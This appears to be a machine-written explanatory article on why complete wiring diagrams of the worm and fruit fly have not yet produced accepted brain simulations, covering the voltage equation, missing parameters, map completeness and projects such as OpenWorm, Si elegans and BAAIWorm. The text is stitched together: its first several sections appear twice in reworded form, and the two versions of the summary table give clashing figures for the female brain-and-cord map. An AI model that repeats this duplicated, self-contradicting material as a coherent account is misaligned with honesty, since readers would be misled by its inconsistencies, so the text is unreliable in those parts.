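# Why complete wiring diagrams have not yet yielded working nervous-system simulations

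## What a wiring diagram records and what a running model needs besides

A wiring diagram of a nervous system, or connectome, maps which neurons connect to which others and by how many synapses. Researchers have had one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. For the adult fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which has roughly 160,000 neurons, they have had a map of the whole brain since 2024 and maps that join the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, since 2025. Nobody has yet turned any of these maps into a computer model that neuroscientists accept as reproducing the animal's nervous system. Some researchers think the wiring omits most of what determines a neuron's activity. Others point to models that already predict a good deal from little besides the wiring. Still others think the missing measurements could be collected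 but haven't been. Judging between these views requires knowing what a diagram contains and what a simulation needs before it can run at all.

### How neurons signal and how microscopists map them

A neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane, and neurons signal by changing one another's voltage. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a transmitter, a small molecule that crosses a gap of 10 to 20 nanometres and opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. Depending on the channels, the receiving cell's voltage rises (excitation) or falls (inhibition). At a gap junction, or electrical synapse, a channel joins the insides of two cells and current passes directly between them. In many fly neurons, a voltage that rises past a threshold sets off a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that runs along the cell's branches and triggers transmitter release. Many worm neurons do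 not spike and instead release transmitter in graded amounts as their voltage changes. Neurons also secrete substances, including short protein chains (neuropeptides), that drift to cells without a synaptic connection to the sender (extrasynaptic signalling).

Electron microscopes can resolve the details of a synapse, which light microscopes cannot, but the tissue has to be dead. Researchers fix it chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice, and follow each neuron from one image to the next. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, describes how Sydney Brenner's laboratory in Cambridge did this for the worm over 15 years. The group bought a room-sized computer for the tracing, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were not enough, so John White and the technician Eileen Southgate traced the cells by hand, writing coloured numbers on large photographic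 prints.

Software now does most of the tracing, but people still correct it, and that work is slow. For the male fly map in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) ran seven microscopes for 13 months and then spent about 44 person-years on corrections. For the female brain-and-cord map in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), researchers cut 7,010 slices, and 155 proofreaders put in about 38.6 person-years.

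A wiring diagram lists neurons and, for each ordered pair, the number of synapses from the first to the second. In the male fly, 25.6 million of these pairs have at least one synapse. The fly maps also include a predicted transmitter for each cell, which a neural network estimates from images of the cell's output sites. The female map used eight candidate transmitters, including acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA.

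### One neuron's voltage, term by term

A model that runs needs a rule for how each neuron's voltage changes from moment to moment. The usual one, give or take notation, is

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_i\,(V_i - E_i) \;+\; \sum_j N_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\,(R_{ij} - V_i) \;+\; \sum_j M_{ij}\,h_{ij}\,(V_j - V_i) \;+\; I_i(t)$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, and the left side is the current that charges its membrane. The terms on the right are the leak, the input through chemical synapses, the input through gap junctions, and any input from outside the model.

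The leak pulls the voltage back towards a resting value $E_i$ with a strength $g_i$. The capacitance $C_i$ is the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. Together they set the time constant $C_i/g_i$, which determines how quickly the effect of an input fades. After one time constant, about 37% of a disturbance remains. A wiring diagram gives some indication of the capacitance, because capacitance grows with membrane area, which a three-dimensional reconstruction shows. The leak depends on which ion channels sit in the membrane, and electron microscopy reveals very little about those or about receptor types (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

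For the chemical term, the wiring diagram supplies $N_{ij}$, the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. It does not supply $a_{ij}$, the conductance that one synapse adds when fully active, or $s_j(t)$, the time course with which transmission switches on and fades. Larger synapses might be stronger, and the 2019 revision of the worm diagram includes synapse sizes. However, *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect*, a study of that revision, uses only the counts because it is unclear how size affects the signal.

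The sign of the connection depends on $R_{ij}$, the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the receiving cell. The synapse excites if $R_{ij}$ is above the cell's threshold and inhibits if it is near or below rest. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009 preprint, published 2011), a revision of the worm's wiring diagram, Varshney, Chen and colleagues could not read the sign off their images. For the one analysis that needed signs, they made what they call a rough guess from the transmitter genes that each neuron expresses. In the fly, the predicted transmitter is a better hint. Acetylcholine usually excites and GABA usually inhibits, but glutamate, which excites most of its targets in a mammal's brain, often inhibits in the fly. The sign ultimately depends on the receptor on the receiving cell, which the images do not show.

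Mistaking excitation for inhibition, or the reverse, can seriously change how a simulated circuit behaves. For example, if two neurons have ten synapses in each direction, the wiring diagram shows the same two arrows whether the neurons excite or inhibit each other. If both excite, each can keep the other active after the input ends. If both inhibit, the more active neuron shuts the other down, and the pair works as a switch. If one excites and the other inhibits, the inhibitory neuron damps the excitatory one, and the pair may oscillate.

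The gap-junction term is simpler, since current runs from the higher voltage to the lower, but the data for it are worse. Varshney and colleagues found 890 gap junctions linking 514 pairs of neurons, and thought that many more were missing because conventional preparation makes them hard to see. They also did not know how to weight a gap junction relative to a chemical synapse, so they analysed the two networks separately for much of the paper. The fly diagrams list only chemical synapses, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Drosophila connectome*, so anyone building a model from them has to set the gap-junction term to zero or guess its values.

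The remaining term, $I_i(t)$, is the outside input. A diagram can identify the sensory neurons, and the female brain-and-cord map traces them to the legs, wings, antennae, gut and aorta. But how a given odour or touch produces current in those cells has to be measured separately. The worm diagrams include the junctions where neurons meet muscle, and *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome* (Emmons, 2024) stresses that the body-wall muscles also send signals back to the nervous system. The diagrams don't show how hard a muscle pulls or how the body then bends, so those mechanics have to come from elsewhere.

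The equation as written omits several things. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest common model of a spiking cell, adds a threshold: when $V_i$ reaches it, the cell fires and the voltage resets. No wiring diagram gives the threshold. Neuromodulators, substances that change how neurons or synapses respond, would make $g_i$ and $a_{ij}$ vary with the animal's state, such as hunger. The usual wiring diagrams leave them out, though *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) separately maps neuropeptide signalling in the worm. Plasticity, the change of synapses with experience, would make $N_{ij}$ and $a_{ij}$ drift over time, but microscopy captures the tissue at a single moment. Running the equation also requires the voltages at time zero. A living brain is always active, and dead tissue retains no trace of that activity.

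Liu, Kim and Shlizerman (2017), in *Functional Connectomics from Data*, use a more compact form for small example networks, in which one signed weight $w$ per connection does the work of $N$, $a$ and $R$ together. It shows clearly what a modeller must do with a diagram. The common shortcut is

$$w_{ij} = q_j\,N_{ij}\,w_0$$

where $q_j$ is +1 or −1 according to the sender's transmitter and $w_0$ is one strength for every synapse in the brain. This reduces the unknown strengths to a single number. Without the shortcut, every connection has its own. For the 2011 worm diagram, with 2,194 chemical connections and 514 electrical ones, that makes 2,708 strengths, before counting signs, leaks and thresholds. For the male fly it makes 25.6 million. Each of them is a free parameter, a number that no measurement has fixed and that the modeller must guess or fit.

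Some calculations avoid the problem by not simulating the brain's activity. The female-map study computes an "influence" score for about 24 billion pairs of neurons, treating the brain as a linear system in which each connection's weight is its share of the receiving cell's synapses. The score has no sign, so it measures how close two cells are in the network but not whether one would excite or silence the other. The paper calls such scores "no substitute for experiments".

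### What "complete" means

Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the male fly map in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) gives the map's published size as 166,700 neurons, and *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from the British research funder UKRI, gives the number of connections. The figures for the 2024 brain come from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), which also cites round numbers for the larva.

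| Diagram | Neurons | Chemical synapses | Remarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | about 5,000 | also 600 gap junctions and 2,000 nerve-muscle junctions | Emmons |
| Worm, revised 2011 | 279 | 6,393 | also 890 gap junctions and 1,410 nerve-muscle junctions; leaves out the pharynx | Varshney and colleagues |
| Worm, revised 2019 | 280 | 3,565 connected pairs (2,194 in the 2011 version) | pairs, not single synapses; leaves out the pharynx | *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* |
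| Fly larva, 2023 | about 3,000 | about 500,000 | | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult female fly, brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | no nerve cord | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult female fly, brain and cord, 2026 | 155,916 | 18% of those detected have both cells identified | lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system | *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* |
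| Adult male fly, brain and cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 124 million | largest so far | MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology; UKRI |

Even wiring diagrams described as complete have gaps and ambiguities. The 1986 worm diagram is a composite, because no single series of slices spanned the whole animal. The 2011 revision by Varshney and colleagues combines partial images of three worms, one of them a male, and they estimated that it was about 90% complete. From antibody staining, they concluded that about 5% of the chemical synapses were missing. Where one output site touches the branches of two cells, even careful work cannot determine from the images which cell receives the signal, or whether both do. Varshney and colleagues counted both.

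Fly wiring diagrams include nearly all the neurons, but their record of synapses is incomplete and partly wrong. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than twice the official figure for the male map, and both numbers have a basis. Software detected 312 million receiving sites, but only 40.1% of the connections, about 125 million, have both ends on a neuron that people had checked. While 94% of the output sites belong to a checked neuron, only 42% of the receiving sites do, since many of those are on fragments that nobody has joined to a cell. The average neuron in the male map is therefore missing more than half of its inputs. The software also missed about one in five real sites, and a similar share of those it detected were false. In the 2024 brain map, 54.5 million of about 130 million synapses are assigned to neurons.

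If the lost inputs are a fair sample of all inputs, a modeller can scale up the ones that remain and still estimate the sum in the equation with little error. Dorkenwald and colleagues report some support for this approach. Cell-type counts and strong connections in their map largely agreed with those in an earlier map of half of another fly's brain. This support is only partial, because two maps that lose the same kind of thin branch for the same reason would also agree with each other. Weak connections, which are very numerous, are more likely to be lost than strong ones.

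## What a wiring diagram records and what a running model needs besides

A wiring diagram of a nervous system, or connectome, maps which neurons connect to which others and by how many synapses. Researchers have had one since 1986 for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. For the adult fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which has roughly 160,000 neurons, they have had a map of the whole brain since 2024 and, since 2025, maps that join the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. Nobody has yet turned any of these maps into a computer model that neuroscientists accept as reproducing the animal's nervous system. Some researchers think the wiring omits most of what determines a neuron's activity. Others point to models that use little besides the wiring and already predict a good deal. Still others think the missing measurements could be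 collected but nobody has done so. Judging between these views requires knowing what a diagram contains and what a simulation needs in order to run.

### How neurons signal and how microscopists map them

A neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane, and neurons signal by changing one another's voltage. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a transmitter, a small molecule that crosses a gap of 10 to 20 nanometres and opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. Depending on the channels, the receiving cell's voltage rises (excitation) or falls (inhibition). At a gap junction, or electrical synapse, a channel joins the insides of two cells and current flows directly between them. In many fly neurons, a voltage that rises past a threshold triggers a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the cell's branches and causes it to release transmitter. Many worm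 neurons don't spike and instead release transmitter in a graded way as their voltage changes. In extrasynaptic signalling, a neuron secretes substances, including short protein chains called neuropeptides, that drift to cells with which the neuron shares no synapse.

Electron microscopes can resolve the details of a synapse, which light microscopes cannot, but the tissue has to be dead. Researchers fix it chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice, and follow each neuron from one image to the next. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how Sydney Brenner's laboratory in Cambridge did this for the worm. The group bought a room-sized computer for the tracing, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were not enough, so John White and the technician Eileen Southgate traced the cells by hand, writing coloured numbers on large photographic prints.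 The project took 15 years.

Software now does most of the tracing, but people correct its errors, which is still slow. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that imaging the male fly took seven microscopes 13 months, and corrections then took about 44 person-years. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) reports that the female brain-and-cord map required 7,010 slices and about 38.6 person-years of work by 155 proofreaders.

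A wiring diagram lists neurons and, for every ordered pair of them, the number of synapses from one to the other. In the male fly, 25.6 million of these pairs have at least one synapse. The fly maps also include a predicted transmitter for each neuron, which an artificial neural network estimates from images of the cell's output sites. For the female map, there were eight possible transmitters, including acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA.

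### One neuron's voltage, term by term

A model that runs needs a rule for how each neuron's voltage changes from moment to moment. The usual one, give or take notation, is

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_i\,(V_i - E_i) \;+\; \sum_j N_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\,(R_{ij} - V_i) \;+\; \sum_j M_{ij}\,h_{ij}\,(V_j - V_i) \;+\; I_i(t)$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, and the left side is the current that charges its membrane. The terms on the right are the leak current, the input through chemical synapses, the input through gap junctions, and any input from outside the model.

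The leak pulls the voltage back towards a resting value $E_i$ with strength $g_i$. The leak and the capacitance $C_i$, the charge needed per unit change in voltage, set the time constant $C_i/g_i$, which describes how long the effect of an input lasts. After one time constant, about 37% of a disturbance remains. A wiring diagram gives some indication of the capacitance, because capacitance grows with membrane area, which a three-dimensional reconstruction shows. The leak depends on which ion channels are in the membrane, and electron microscopy reveals very little about those or about receptor types, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

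For the chemical term, the diagram supplies $N_{ij}$, the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. It does not include $a_{ij}$, the conductance that one synapse adds when fully active, or $s_j(t)$, the time course of transmission as it switches on and fades. Bigger synapses might be stronger, and the 2019 revision of the worm diagram includes synapse sizes. However, *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect*, a study of that revision, uses only the counts because it is unclear how size affects the signal.

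$R_{ij}$, the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the receiving cell, sets the sign of the connection. The synapse excites if $R_{ij}$ is above the cell's threshold and inhibits if it is near or below the resting voltage. Varshney, Chen and colleagues could not determine signs from their images when they revised the worm's wiring diagram (*Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, 2009 preprint, published in a journal in 2011). For the one analysis that needed signs, they made what they call a rough guess from the transmitter genes that the neurons express. In the fly, the predicted transmitter is a better guide to the sign. Acetylcholine usually excites and GABA usually inhibits. Glutamate often inhibits in the fly, although it excites most of its targets in a mammal's brain. However, the sign ultimately depends on the receptor on the receiving cell, which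 the images do not show.

Mistaking an excitatory synapse for an inhibitory one, or the reverse, can change how a simulated circuit behaves. If two neurons each make ten synapses onto the other, the wiring diagram shows the same two arrows whether the synapses excite or inhibit. If both neurons excite, each can keep the other active after the input has gone. If both inhibit, the more active one shuts the other down, and the pair works as a switch. If one excites and the other inhibits, the inhibitory neuron damps the excitatory one, and the pair may oscillate.

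The gap-junction term is simpler, since current runs from the higher voltage to the lower through $M_{ij}$ junctions of conductance $h_{ij}$ each, but the data for it are worse. Varshney and colleagues found 890 gap junctions linking 514 pairs of neurons, and thought that many more were missing because conventional preparation makes them hard to see. They also did not know how to weight a gap junction relative to a chemical synapse, so they analysed the two networks separately before combining them. The fly diagrams list only chemical synapses, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Drosophila connectome*, so a model that takes its wiring from them has to guess the whole gap-junction term or set it to zero.

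The remaining term is $I_i(t)$, the outside input. A diagram can identify the sensory neurons, and the female brain-and-cord map links them to the legs, wings, antennae and even the aorta, but how a given odour or touch turns into current in those cells has to be measured separately. At the output end, the worm diagrams include the junctions where neurons meet muscle, and Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome*, stresses that the body-wall muscles also send signals back to the nervous system. The diagrams don't record how hard a muscle pulls or how the body then bends, so a model must get these mechanics from elsewhere.

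The equation as it stands omits several things. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest common model of a spiking cell, adds a threshold. When $V_i$ reaches it, the cell fires and the voltage resets. No wiring diagram gives this threshold. Neuromodulators, substances that change how neurons or synapses respond, would make $g_i$ and $a_{ij}$ vary with the animal's state, such as hunger. Wiring diagrams usually leave them out, though *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps neuropeptide signalling in the worm separately. Plasticity, the change of synapses with experience, would make $N_{ij}$ and $a_{ij}$ drift over time, but the microscope images the tissue at a single moment. Starting the equation also requires the voltages at time zero. A living brain is always active, and a diagram of dead tissue does not record that activity.

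Liu, Kim and Shlizerman (2017), in *Functional Connectomics from Data*, use a more compact form for small example networks, in which one signed weight $w$ per connection does the work of $N$, $a$ and $R$ together. To get such weights out of a diagram, a modeller can take the shortcut

$$w_{ij} = q_j\,N_{ij}\,w_0$$

where $q_j$ is +1 or −1 according to the sender's transmitter and $w_0$ is one strength for every synapse in the brain. This reduces the unknown strengths to a single number. Without the shortcut, every connection has its own. For the 2011 worm diagram, with 2,194 chemical connections and 514 electrical ones, that makes 2,708 strengths, before counting signs, leaks and thresholds. For the male fly it makes 25.6 million. Each of them is a free parameter, a number that no measurement has fixed and that the modeller must guess or fit.

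Some calculations avoid the problem because they don't try to simulate realistic activity. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* provides an "influence" score for about 24 billion pairs of neurons, calculated by treating the nervous system as a linear network where each connection's weight is its share of the receiving cell's synapses. The score has no sign, so it measures roughly how close two cells are in the network, not whether one would excite or inhibit the other. The paper describes such scores as "no substitute for experiments".

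### What "complete" means

The male fly map appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). Its count of 166,700 neurons comes from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), and its number of connections comes from *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, by UKRI, the British research funder. The figures for the 2024 brain come from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), which also cites round numbers for the larva. The synapse total for the female brain-and-cord map is a sum of that paper's regional counts.

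| Diagram | Neurons | Chemical synapses | Remarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | about 5,000 | also 600 gap junctions and 2,000 nerve-muscle junctions | Emmons |
| Worm, revised 2011 | 279 | 6,393 | also 890 gap junctions and 1,410 nerve-muscle junctions; omits the pharynx | Varshney and colleagues |
| Worm, revised 2019 | 280 | 3,565 connections (2,194 in the 2011 version) | counts connected pairs, each with one or more synapses; omits the pharynx | *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* |
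| Fly larva, 2023 | about 3,000 | about 500,000 | | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult female fly, brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | no nerve cord | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult female fly, brain and cord, 2026 | 155,916 | about 36 million with both cells identified | lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system | *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* |
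| Adult male fly, brain and cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 124 million | largest by number of neurons | MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology; UKRI |

Wiring diagrams described as complete can still have gaps. The 1986 worm diagram is a composite, because no single series of slices spanned the whole animal. The 2011 revision combines partial images of three worms, one of them a male, and Varshney and colleagues put it at about 90% complete. They concluded from antibody staining that about 5% of the chemical synapses were missing. Where an output site touches the branches of two cells, the images do not show whether one or both receive the signal, or which one. The 2011 counts include both possible connections.

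Maps of the fly nervous system include nearly all the neurons, but their record of the synapses is much less complete. *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, in The New Indian Express, gives more than twice the official figure for the male map, and both numbers have a basis in the preprint. Software detected 312 million receiving sites, and in 40.1% of the connections, or about 125 million, both ends belonged to a neuron that people had checked. Checked neurons account for 94% of the output sites but only 42% of the receiving sites, so the average neuron in the male map is missing more than half of its inputs. The software also missed about one in five real sites, and a similar share of the sites it detected were false. In the female brain-and-cord map, only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides.

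If the lost inputs are a fair sample of all inputs, a modeller can scale up the ones that remain and still compute the sums in the equation with little error. Some evidence supports this. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that cell-type counts and strong connections in the 2024 map largely agreed with those in an earlier map of half of another fly's brain. The agreement is not conclusive, because two maps that miss the same kind of thin branch for the same reason would also agree with each other. Weak connections are probably more likely to be lost than strong ones.

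A wiring diagram also depends on which animal was mapped. Varshney and colleagues put the reproducibility of connections between worms at more than 75%, which is high but leaves room for many differences. Worms also gain connections as they mature. *Edge-colored directed subgraph enumeration on the connectome* lists eight worms with 225 neurons mapped in each, and the total rises from 775 connections at hatching to 2,193 and 2,189 in two adults. The similar adult totals do not show that the two worms have the same connections. In flies the broad plan is stable, but the principal neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about smells, vary a lot between individuals, and some of their connections look close to random. Wiring differs by sex too, with 12% of neurons in the male brain showing differences from the female, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology.

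Comparing two maps does not cleanly isolate differences between animals, because differences in data quality look much like them. There are also few adult fly maps to compare. As a result, modellers usually have wiring from one animal and activity recordings from others. Zanichelli and colleagues describe data sets with both from the same individual as "exceptionally rare".

### Simulation, emulation and three standards of success

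Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", terms people often use interchangeably, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a nervous system's outputs for given inputs by any internal means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

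The clause about a chosen level of detail is important because it lets an emulation at the level of whole neurons omit individual ion channels. Whether that level is fine enough is an unsettled empirical question. The same report also defines a "minimal brain emulation" by requirements along seven dimensions, including accurate connectivity, cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate. Its faithfulness must be measured separately, and the field has no standard tests for this.

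Without such tests, claims that a model works tend to rest on one of three standards. A model meets the circuit standard if it predicts what named circuits do, for example which neurons drive feeding or grooming in the fly. This standard is the easiest to meet because the answer may depend mostly on which neurons connect to which, so a model can get it right even with poor values for everything else.

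The network standard is stricter because the model must predict both activity across the whole network and its response to perturbation (switching a chosen neuron on or off to see what changes elsewhere). It must do so in animals whose data the modeller did not use for fitting, since a model with thousands of free parameters can match a single recording for the wrong reasons. Perturbations matter because passive recordings often fail to single out one set of parameters. Testing is also hard because, as of September 2025, no laboratory had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and recordings of the worm covered only about half.

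Most people who ask why there is no digital worm have the animal standard in mind. A model meets this standard if it reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour, including learning, through the right internal causes. To do that, it needs a body and surroundings, so that its movements change what it senses next, and a rule for plasticity, which no wiring diagram contains. A virtual worm that only crawls convincingly would be a simulation in the sense above but would not meet the animal standard.

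## What worm simulations have achieved since the 1986 wiring diagram

When John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, computers could already handle a network of 302 neurons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), a survey discussed at length on the web forum LessWrong, found only three projects that had tried to assemble a complete simulated worm, though its author had expected one to exist after 25 years.

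The earliest modellers worked on the worm's body. In 1991 Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a theory of how a worm crawls over a surface, including the forces between the two. Two years later they extended it to cover how the interneurons (cells that sit between sensory and motor neurons) control the motor neurons. A 1992 book put the wiring into a database, with programs in BASIC and FORTRAN for exploring it. *The Si elegans project* (Petrushin, Ferrara and Blau, 2016) reports that other researchers cited the book as a general reference more often than they used it to analyse the worm.

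The three attempts to simulate a whole worm came between 1997 and 2005. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, was meant to include the body and all the neurons, synapses and senses, according to the history of the field kept by OpenWorm, a later project. The Oregon group published only parts of this. They worked out simple rules a worm could use to compute whether a chemical's concentration is rising or falling, and used them to steer a robot. The Perfect C. elegans Project, a collaboration between Sony, Keio University and the University of Maryland, released an initial report and some software for displaying the embryo's development, then stopped.

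The Virtual C. elegans Project, at the universities of Hiroshima and Osaka, simulated a worm that backed away from a poke on the head. Nobody had measured the strengths of the connections, so the researchers searched for strengths that produced this response, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best of many guesses and recombines them. The retreat is poor evidence about the real worm's circuit because the researchers selected for it.

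Other groups simulated worm locomotion fairly well while leaving out most of the wiring. *Gait modulation in C. elegans* (Boyle, Berri and Cohen, 2012) presents a model in which sensory feedback generates the undulations. The model reproduced the full range of movement between swimming in liquid and crawling on dense gel. Convincing locomotion evidently does not require all 302 neurons, so crawling is a fairly easy test for a model that includes them all.

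### OpenWorm

On 1 January 2010 the software engineer Giovanni Idili posted a New Year's resolution on Twitter to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, took up the idea, and a year later he, Idili and Matteo Cantarelli founded OpenWorm, an open-source project that anyone could join. Within weeks they recruited Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, two programmers in Russia who already had a simulated worm body.

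In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, Larson argued that a simulation could organise the known gaps in the data. For example, modellers could assign each synapse a provisional sign and replace it when somebody measured the real one. The project's first product was a structural description of all 302 neurons in NeuroML, a standard file format for neuron models. The group planned to add the connections, then whatever they could find about each cell's electrical properties.

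The neural part of OpenWorm became c302, a program that generates network models of the worm at several levels of detail. In the simplest, called parameter set A, every neuron is an integrate-and-fire cell and each synapse delivers a brief pulse of current or conductance that rises and decays at fixed rates. The modellers choose the constants missing from the wiring diagram. The project also worked with Hodgkin-Huxley models, in which ion channels open and close as the voltage changes. These models represent real membranes more closely but need many more parameters per cell.

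A separate program, Sibernetic, simulates the body. It uses smoothed particle hydrodynamics, which represents matter as many particles and computes the pressure and friction each receives from its neighbours. The same method can therefore handle both the liquid or gel around the worm and the soft tissue inside it. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) presents the combination of neuron models and soft body as the core of the project. The first goal was locomotion, with 302 neurons driving 95 body-wall muscle cells.

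Researchers disagree on how far OpenWorm's body model, Sibernetic, was ever integrated with its nervous-system model, c302. The project's 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, reports that the team had unified the two. Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, write that nobody has yet integrated OpenWorm's tools into one framework, and that feedback from the body to the nervous system remains unresolved. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) partly reconciles these accounts by stating that OpenWorm-style integrations "remained largely open-loop". In an open-loop model, the neurons can drive the muscles to bend the body, but the bending does not change what the neurons sense.

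OpenWorm has produced a virtual body that can move through a simulated fluid or gel. When Petrushin and colleagues reviewed the project in 2016, the muscles were in place but the ventral nerve cord, which contains most of the motor neurons for crawling, was only partly implemented. Larson had told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way towards where we need to get", according to a 2021 LessWrong post, *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. His figure is an impression, since the project had no agreed way to measure its progress.

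OpenWorm made five releases between September 2011 and January 2014 and raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in May 2014. Its published timeline ends in the summer of 2015. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, the project still exists, but a lack of data has kept it from making substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in ten years. The essay's author is developing a different approach to the same problem and so has some stake in this verdict, but the 2025 and 2026 papers give little reason to dispute it. Two of the newer projects described below reuse parts of OpenWorm's software.

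### Nemaload and Si elegans

David Dalrymple, then at MIT, wanted to measure first and model later, because he thought the wiring diagram alone was of little help. His project, Nemaload, relied on optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons that carry light-sensitive proteins. Petrushin and colleagues list four stages:

1. Breed worms whose neurons carry both a fluorescent indicator of calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and proteins that let light excite or inhibit the cell.
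2. Record the activity of single neurons in worms that move freely.
3. Excite neurons one at a time with a holographic two-photon microscope, which can aim light at a chosen cell, and see what each contributes to behaviour.
4. Build a model from these data, run it in a simulated environment, and compare its behaviour with the real worm's.

In the 2011 discussion, Dalrymple described the third stage as thousands of perturbations run in a fast loop, with a statistical model used to select each one. He expected to finish in two to three years.

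He left in 2012, according to both the 2021 post and the Asterisk essay, and has since given money as one reason. Some work may have continued without him, since Nemaload ran until October 2013 according to OpenWorm's history, and its activities merged into OpenWorm in 2014 according to Petrushin and colleagues. None of these accounts mentions a data set or model from the project. Because nobody completed Nemaload, it is not evidence that the approach fails. The tools were also new, and a technique for viewing all the worm's neurons at once appeared only in May 2014.

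Si elegans, a project the European Union funded from 2013, concentrated on hardware. Real neurons all work at the same time, but an ordinary processor updates simulated ones largely in turn. The design therefore gave each neuron its own field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. It called for 329 FPGAs, 302 for neurons and 27 for muscles. Each had 359,200 logic modules, enough to simulate details that modellers usually omit, such as the way a cell's branches filter incoming signals.

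The group first planned to transmit synaptic signals as light, with each neuron's lamp shining through its own patterned mask onto detectors belonging to the neurons it connects to. They later replaced the masks with tiny movable mirrors so that users could change the wiring. Because of the cost and complexity, they used this system only for the 20 neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Another 279 neurons exchanged signals over Ethernet, and the group left out the remaining three, which have few or no synapses. They also gave up real-time operation so that every chip could finish its calculation before the next step began.

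The design included a closed loop, in which a virtual worm would move about a virtual dish, meet touch, chemicals or temperature gradients, and send what it sensed back to the chips. *Modeling Behavioral Experiment Interaction and Environmental Stimuli for a Synthetic C. elegans* (Mujika, Leškovský and colleagues, 2017) presents models of a wide range of such stimuli. But users had to supply the neuron models. Petrushin and colleagues compared the platform to a 1970s personal computer, with working hardware and a basic operating system, and said its usefulness would depend on what other researchers contributed. They did not report a run in which the virtual worm behaved like a real one.

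### BAAIWorm

Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. It uses OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse dynamics and three-dimensional body, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Unlike OpenWorm, it also feeds information from the environment back to the sensory neurons. According to its preprint, *MetaWorm*, the model was built because earlier data-driven models had covered either the brain or the body and its environment.

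The network has 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, which the researchers chose because published studies had linked them to sensation and locomotion. Each model neuron has many compartments that follow the cell's real shape, so a signal can weaken or arrive late as it travels along a branch. The group took the shapes and connections from anatomical data and the ion channels from published channel models and electrical recordings of single cells. At that point, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), a repost of a passage from the paper, the model was "only structurally accurate", meaning it lacked realistic activity across the network.

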